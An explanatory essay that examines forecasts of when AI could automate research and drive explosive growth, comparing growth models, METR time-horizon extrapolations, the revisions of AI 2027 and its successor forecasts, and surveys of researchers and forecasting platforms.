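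Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce ideas that make further automation possible, and simulate two versions of the model. If machines improve as they have across the private economy, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. If every industry changes as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In this faster version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. But it starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the actual trend.

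A single number, Φ, separates the two versions, much as r does for software. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. For an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year in total, Jones and Tonetti give the approximation

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x)/3

Here 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own productivity, and x is the percentage by which the share of tasks still done by people shrinks each year. x starts at 1.7 in the slower version, where Φ is just below 1, and at 4 in the faster version, where Φ is about 2. The threshold for an eventual explosion is an x of 1.75, so past automation was already almost fast enough to cause one, and weak links mainly delay it.

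Capital's share of income may not give much warning either. In the main case of the faster version, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays near 37 per cent while growth explodes. An economy could therefore fail Nordhaus's test and still be heading for a singularity.

For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had performed in which years, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicated, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the private economy would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

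The choice of precedent matters even more. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor says Jones's fastest scenario has 13 per cent growth by 2040, but expects at least 30 per cent, believing automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Past automation, even of computing, is weak evidence about machines that could learn almost any job. Jones and Tonetti's model also automates goods and ideas through a single process, so it can't represent a world in which AI research gets years ahead of everything else.

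AI could cause sudden harm even if weak links prevent sudden economic growth. Jones points out that breaking one link can damage a whole chain, so someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### From invention to use

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains the delay differently. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but only as people slowly adopted them. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

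They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate with programming. Researchers first invent a capability, such as a language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users try it, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt, and software might become extremely personalised. Better models directly speed up only the first stage.

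The last stage may be the slowest, because it often requires many parties to change together. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an example, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient. In law, both sides may use their new productivity against each other.

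Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly, and they wrote that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, because they think many limits on its power lie outside the system. However, they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

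They have kept to this position through the rapid progress of 2026. Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In it, they call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement.

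They are right that better test scores don't refute a claim about adoption. But their claim depends on AI remaining a tool that existing organisations have to absorb. An AI system that could do a whole job would require less staff retraining, and founders could build new companies around it instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. Regulators and customers might still hold such companies back, though probably more in medicine than in software.

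One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly some barriers to adoption can fall. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The obstacle was that users had to select these models from a menu. Use rose dramatically once OpenAI made GPT-5 select the right kind of model automatically.

### What adoption figures can show

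AI adoption is rising, but not explosively. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031.

Such figures measure how many firms use AI, but not how much work it does for them. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. Narayanan's 2025 slides give a narrower measure, estimating that generative AI is used for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. That estimate is now old, and heavy users may now use AI for a much larger share of their hours.

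The survey is good evidence that most American firms had not adopted AI by the summer of 2026, despite large gains in what models could do. It also counts against the idea that firms adopt a capability as soon as it exists. But it describes AI that mostly assists people, so it can't show how quickly output would respond to AI that replaced them. A sudden change could also begin at very few of the country's millions of firms, such as Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code.

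Growth figures may provide even less warning. In the slower version of their model, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3 per cent of tasks. Growth explodes in the first and fades in the second, but the two are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A break would show up earlier in the rate at which people's share of tasks is shrinking. A jump in that rate from 1.7 to 4 per cent a year would move the economy from the slower version of the model to the faster one, long before GDP showed the difference.

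## How do forecasters get a date out of trends and models?

Forecasters who name a year mostly use measures other than economic growth, because growth would reveal an explosion only late. They pick a quantity, estimate how fast it grows, decide what level it must reach for the event to happen, and calculate the date from those. The choice of level can move the date by years, and it usually has the least evidence behind it.

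### Curves fitted to long-run history

The most exact date of all comes from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published a paper on world population in *Science* in 1960. They fitted a finite-time curve to estimates covering about two thousand years:

N = 179/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population in billions and t is the year. The curve reaches infinity at t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way. That Friday has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

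| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The forecast looked good for thirty years, and in 1990 the population was slightly larger than the curve predicted. But staying on the curve required annual growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8 per cent in 1990 and 1 per cent in 2020.

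The fit failed because its central assumption stopped being true. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger population would be better at overcoming natural limits, so growth would speed up as numbers rose. Instead, as people became richer and better educated, they had fewer children. The population total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, so checking only the total would have revealed the problem about a decade later than checking the rate.

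David Roodman applied a similar idea to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks disrupt it, so the model produces a range of possible futures. In the median future, output becomes infinite around 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, though he did not believe output would actually become infinite.

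Roodman's date depends on extra output leading to more people, and so to more ideas. Falling birth rates have cut that link, and the world economy has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the two decades before. AI workers could restore the link, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue, but twelve thousand years of output data do not show when such workers will arrive.

### Cotra's comparison with the brain

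Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, tried to date that arrival directly in 2020, also for Open Philanthropy. She asked when somebody could afford to train an AI able to transform the economy, and used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation this would take. Her estimates ranged from roughly 10^24 operations, the number a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41, the number all nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. She weighted the comparisons by plausibility and projected how quickly spending would rise, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Her median date was around 2050, which she moved to around 2040 two years later.

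Because estimates of the requirement span 17 orders of magnitude, the weights largely determine the answer. But the forecast's clearest error was in one of the trends. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data and finds that she was close on spending and chip prices, but had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. She had warned readers that she had done very little research on that input.

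The error compounds, so after five years algorithms are 243 times as efficient at 200 per cent a year, compared with 3.7 times at 30 per cent. The computing power used in training has also grown about 3.6-fold a year. With that growth included, effective computing power increases a millionfold in about nine years at Cotra's 30 per cent and about six at the real rate of 200 per cent.

### From hours to a working year

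METR's time horizons avoid comparisons with the brain. METR gives AI agents about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. Each model tries a task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, because both sides equal 1 when t = h. The slope β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80 per cent success, the left side is 4, so the 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

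The horizon measures a task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours on a task of that difficulty. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many agents could divide them. The parts of a long task must depend on one another, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes a new fault.

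In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50 per cent horizon at "at least 16 hours". Suppose a forecaster wants to date the arrival of a 2,000-hour horizon, about one working year. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings. Starting from METR's estimate of 3.1 hours for the 80 per cent horizon, reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.3 doublings.

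The table gives the resulting dates for three doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found 89 days for models since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months. METR's original estimate was seven months for the period since 2019. The first row uses an easier target, one working month of 167 hours.

| Start and target | Doublings | Every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
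|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% to a working month | 3.4 | January 2027 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| 16 hours at 50% to a working year | 7.0 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% to a working year | 9.3 | mid-2028 | spring 2029 | summer 2031 |

All nine dates come from one model's results, and they span more than four years. A date can also move when the assumed trend stays the same. The older *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* applied a four-month doubling time to earlier data and put the working month at the end of 2027. The same doubling time gives spring 2027 when the starting point is Mythos Preview.

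The fastest trend may be the least likely to last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from success and failure. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large share, that spending can grow only as fast as the budgets do, so the piece forecasts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027.

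### How much can the measurements bear?

METR's error bars are wide. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's designers, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval spans three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress at the four-month rate.

Choices in the analysis add to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Using only the private tasks, which developers could not have seen in training, lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's real results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's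 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved. Removing odd failures on easy tasks makes the best-fitting curve steeper, which nearly doubles the 80 per cent horizon but lowers the 50 per cent one.

These errors have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Cutting the starting horizon from 12 hours to 7 delays the date by about three months if the horizon doubles every four months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because it is repeated in each of the seven doublings, which is why the second row of the table runs from late 2027 to spring 2030.

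The target of a working year is a more serious weakness, because it is nearly 70 times as long as METR's longest task, which takes a person no more than 30 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that they are not robust enough to extrapolate from. The seven doublings therefore start at the edge of what METR can reliably measure.

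It is unclear what a year-long horizon would mean. Every task in METR's collection is self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. The measurements can't be used to tell, because the tasks include no conversations with people. The note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", though its author still stands by the slow long-run trend and the 2030 date it originally gave for a horizon of one working month.

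Horizons also vary with the kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and METR would need far more tasks to measure a horizon at that reliability.

### A straight line or a bend?

The examples so far assume a constant doubling time, but one can reasonably argue that doublings must eventually get faster. If an AI could do every task a person can do, however long the task, its horizon would be infinite, and a quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. But this argument gives no date for the speedup, and the data are little help in estimating one.

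*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the task results with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Four growth curves fit the data equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if the doubling time is constant, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 under one kind of accelerating growth. The same analysis suggests that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long. If so, the last row of the table needs another 3.3 doublings, which moves its date from spring 2029 to spring 2030.

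In April, Epoch AI found that on the three measures that showed an acceleration (its own index, METR's 50 per cent horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), an exponential trend followed by a faster one predicted unseen data better than a single curve that kept accelerating. This supports using a recent doubling time, but it doesn't support assuming that doubling times will keep shrinking.

The sharpest challenge to horizons estimated from benchmarks comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how often AI completes tasks of different lengths for their staff. It puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for badly specified tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

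Part of the gap comes from the people used for comparison. METR's testers are new to each task, while an OpenAI engineer who knows the code might do the same job up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work. Even the whole gap wouldn't delay the date for very long if real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark ones. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubling every four months, real-world horizons would reach 2,000 hours in early 2031.

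Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. If that continues, the dates forecast from benchmarks are far too early. But five months is a short record, and staff may give a better model harder work of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement.

### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project combines several trends in a simulation of AI research. It became known for AI 2027, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the co-authors, the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because he still thought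 it the most likely single year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. His co-authors had later medians, and the piece suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of possible futures.

A supporting model used time horizons to date a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly more demanding than an Automated Coder. In its accelerating version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticised this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes five months, all later doublings together take another 45, so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. A horizon that started a thousand times shorter would need ten more doublings to reach any given level, but it would still become infinite after 50 months. The forecast date therefore depends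 mostly on the 10 per cent assumption and very little on the measured capability of AI.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* said that nobody should trust the model completely and that the forecasters also relied on other evidence. It argued that combining a model with intuition is better than using intuition alone. The forecasters first thought the objections would not change their median much, but later conceded that the resulting changes might.

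A model is more likely to improve on intuition if users can see which of its inputs are intuitions. The later versions make this easier, because anyone can change the parameters on the project's website. METR's note on limitations shows that changing only how quickly doublings get easier can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Later, then sooner

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that it allowed for much less help from AI before that point.

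Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four main reasons. They switched to METR's revised tasks and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months, but it isn't based on any new measurement of what automating a company's coding requires.

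By August the group had grown unhappy with time horizons, partly because no horizon obviously corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

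The first number, uplift, is the least reliable of the three. Kokotajlo took his lower bound of 1.04 from METR's trials, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

The full model also has a version based on revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess how much the company would earn when it reaches an Automated Coder and work backwards to the capability required. Each forecaster weighted the three versions and then adjusted the result by judgement.

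The next table gives the successive median dates. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Before August, the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a slowdown.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
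| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

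### Grading the scenario

The group also compares the pace of actual progress with the pace AI 2027 predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In August the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

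However, a single average can hide slow progress on individual measures. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that by the group's own estimate, AI's help to researchers had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average, and neither directly measures what AI can do in real work. The reply was that revenue, which does reflect real use, had since overtaken the prediction. But customers can pay for useful AI that does nothing to speed up AI research, and the scenario depends on faster research to reach superintelligence.

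Some of the story's other predictions for mid-2026 failed. For example, China merges its AI projects in the story, but in August the forecasters found no sign that it had done so. They thought the predicted gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was roughly right.

### How one report moved the dates

Forecasters lacked an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research until METR published its November report on Anthropic. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts based on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

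METR guesses that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the original, which implies that AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Treating the causes as multiplying each other, and assigning AI 80 per cent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, also gives about 1.7 (2^0.8).

This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the forecasters had judged that the world was behind it. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the fastest of the three, an effect this large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance.

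The chance was low because speeding up researchers doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so making research 1.7 times as fast requires 2.9 times the effective labour. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7, which by the same formula speeds up research by a factor of only 1.3. Since December 2025 the model had also assumed, as a correction to AI 2027, that AI would help rather little until it could do all the coding. If METR is right, that correction went in the wrong direction.

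Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss but reached no firm conclusion. They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour exponentially | mid-2028 |
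| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to software research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can sustain a runaway | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
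| The same, also requiring a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |

The two results for research taste differ in whether they allow for uncertain parameters. The two for the capability index differ in whether they assume AI was already helping a year ago. If all the help came in the past 12 months, the help must be growing faster, which puts SAR in July. Most of the simple methods ignore the speed-up that further automation would bring, so their dates might be too late, but self-reports might be too optimistic.

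All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. This is a very large revision for Lifland, whose median forecast in August for an easier milestone, an Automated Coder, was January 2030.

The February date needs the most caution. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold estimate, which were fewer than one in 25 in Kokotajlo's version. In those simulations, AI was already unusually good at research. In the median one, its research taste had matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. Early results from the company P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5's research taste is as good as experts' on tasks with checkable answers, but the human judges in the July shadow evaluations rejected both papers that agents produced.

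Filtering also treats METR's guess as exact, although at the low end of METR's range AI's contribution is only about 1.2-fold. When a measurement is this uncertain and this unlikely under a model, the usual statistical estimate falls between the measurement and the model's prediction. The forecasters could keep every simulation and give more weight to those closer to METR's estimate. That would still make the forecast date for SAR earlier, but by less than filtering does.

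Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, trusted the report and agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but did not accept the new dates. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and noted that in exponential forecasts, small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

### How independent are the methods?

Seven estimates fall between early 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them share their data, their structure or the people who chose their parameters. Because the same mistake could affect several of them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

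In August, Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, and took the agreement as some reason for confidence. But all three forecasts use the same simulation of research and the same projections of computing power, and the same person chose each threshold. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

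The November methods overlap even more. The extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of the full model, and both depend on METR's report about Anthropic. The estimate based on the capability index uses that report too, along with staff reports. The automation ratings are Anthropic's own. Davidson's model assumes a runaway, but the likelihood of one is disputed. The methods use perhaps three separate kinds of evidence (test scores, staff estimates and automation ratings), and all three depend heavily on Anthropic.

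Much of that evidence is also secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself wants far more concrete evidence. Naam mentions an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's share is below 80 per cent, and most of the November dates move later together.

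Benchmark trends are not a separate check either. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which implies three doublings a year, or one every four months. A forecaster who gets a four-month doubling time from both METR's chart and the index has largely counted the same progress twice.

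The older methods share less with the recent ones. Roodman's output curve uses no AI data, and Cotra's calculation starts from biology. Their median dates were around 2047 and 2050, but Roodman's curve can't show when AI will arrive, and Cotra's calculation badly underestimated algorithmic progress. The best independent evidence is probably the record of real tasks at OpenAI and Google, which comes from other companies and from work not designed as a test. It points to later dates than any method in the November table.

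## What do experts, forecasting platforms and markets expect, and how have earlier dates fared?

The November forecasts relied mostly on evidence from one company, Anthropic. Surveys, forecasting platforms and bond markets could serve as a check, because they draw on far more people, most of whom have no connection with the company. Their dates for human-level AI range from 2028 to 2098, but much of that spread arises because the estimates were made at different times and often for different events.

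### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, beginning in 2016. It asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so rewording can't explain much of the change in the answers. It ran a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

The main event forecast in these surveys is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, says researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

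These surveys don't fit the common joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away, and neither does an older poll. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, with a nine in ten chance by 2075. More than a decade after the poll first appeared, the median among surveyed researchers still falls in that range.

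When AI Impacts asked the same researchers when all occupations would become fully automatable, the median answer in the 2024 survey was 2098, 56 years later than their median for all tasks. In the 2023 round the gap was even larger, with medians of 2047 and 2116. This is odd, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe the question as being about when occupations could be automated, so slow adoption shouldn't matter. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of harder cases when they picture a whole job, such as a surgeon's, than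 when they picture a list of tasks.

The medians also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives three years, each paired with a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose half the respondents were certain AI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2090. Averaging their probabilities would give a 50 per cent chance of AI arriving by any year in between, so an analyst could report almost any median from 2030 to 2090, even though no respondent expected a date between the two.

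The respondents may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. For the 2023 round, Sandkühler and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. Respondents could still differ in ways they didn't measure, such as how much they think about AI's future. Researchers at frontier developers, who have seen unreleased models, are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less.

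A much smaller poll from October 2026 gives earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years. Yet 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent of the sample must think both that AGI is here or less than five years away and that it needs such a breakthrough.

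### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which repeatedly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records of forecasting geopolitical questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

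Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that headlines tend to omit. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

The wording of LEAP's questions has caused one mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented a figure of 23 per cent as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The Institute corrected the description after criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario fitted best. That share can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. If every expert expected an ambiguous outcome that 23 per cent of the panel would call "rapid",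 the forecast would be 23 per cent, although nobody expected most of the panel to call progress rapid.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Weakly general AI here means a single system that can hold a convincing conversation, do well in exams and play an old video game. The general system must also have physical skills, including the ability to assemble a complicated model car. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

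| Source and date of answers | Who answered | Event | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same survey | All occupations become fully automatable | The same | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
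| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | General AI, including physical tasks | None | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Broad intellectual work at the level of a well-trained person | None | 2029 to 2031 |

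So one newspaper can report AGI in 2028 and another AGI in 2050, and both can be quoting their sources correctly, because the sources define AGI differently. A system could pass a fixed set of exams and conversations in 2028 and still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy. The Institute's event requires AI to beat very good professionals in every such occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where AI does worst.

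Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The Metaculus question that includes physical tasks has a median about 18 years earlier than that of the Institute's experts, even though the experts' definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical. The two groups probably disagree about AI itself. All the answers in the table also predate METR's November report.

### What researchers say about automating their own work

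For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the reasoning behind their views, which a median doesn't show. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, takes over pieces of research and eventually runs whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. Computing power was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews. Fifteen researchers also distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder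 to automate. Two disagreed slightly, saying that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and the hard part is telling which are good.

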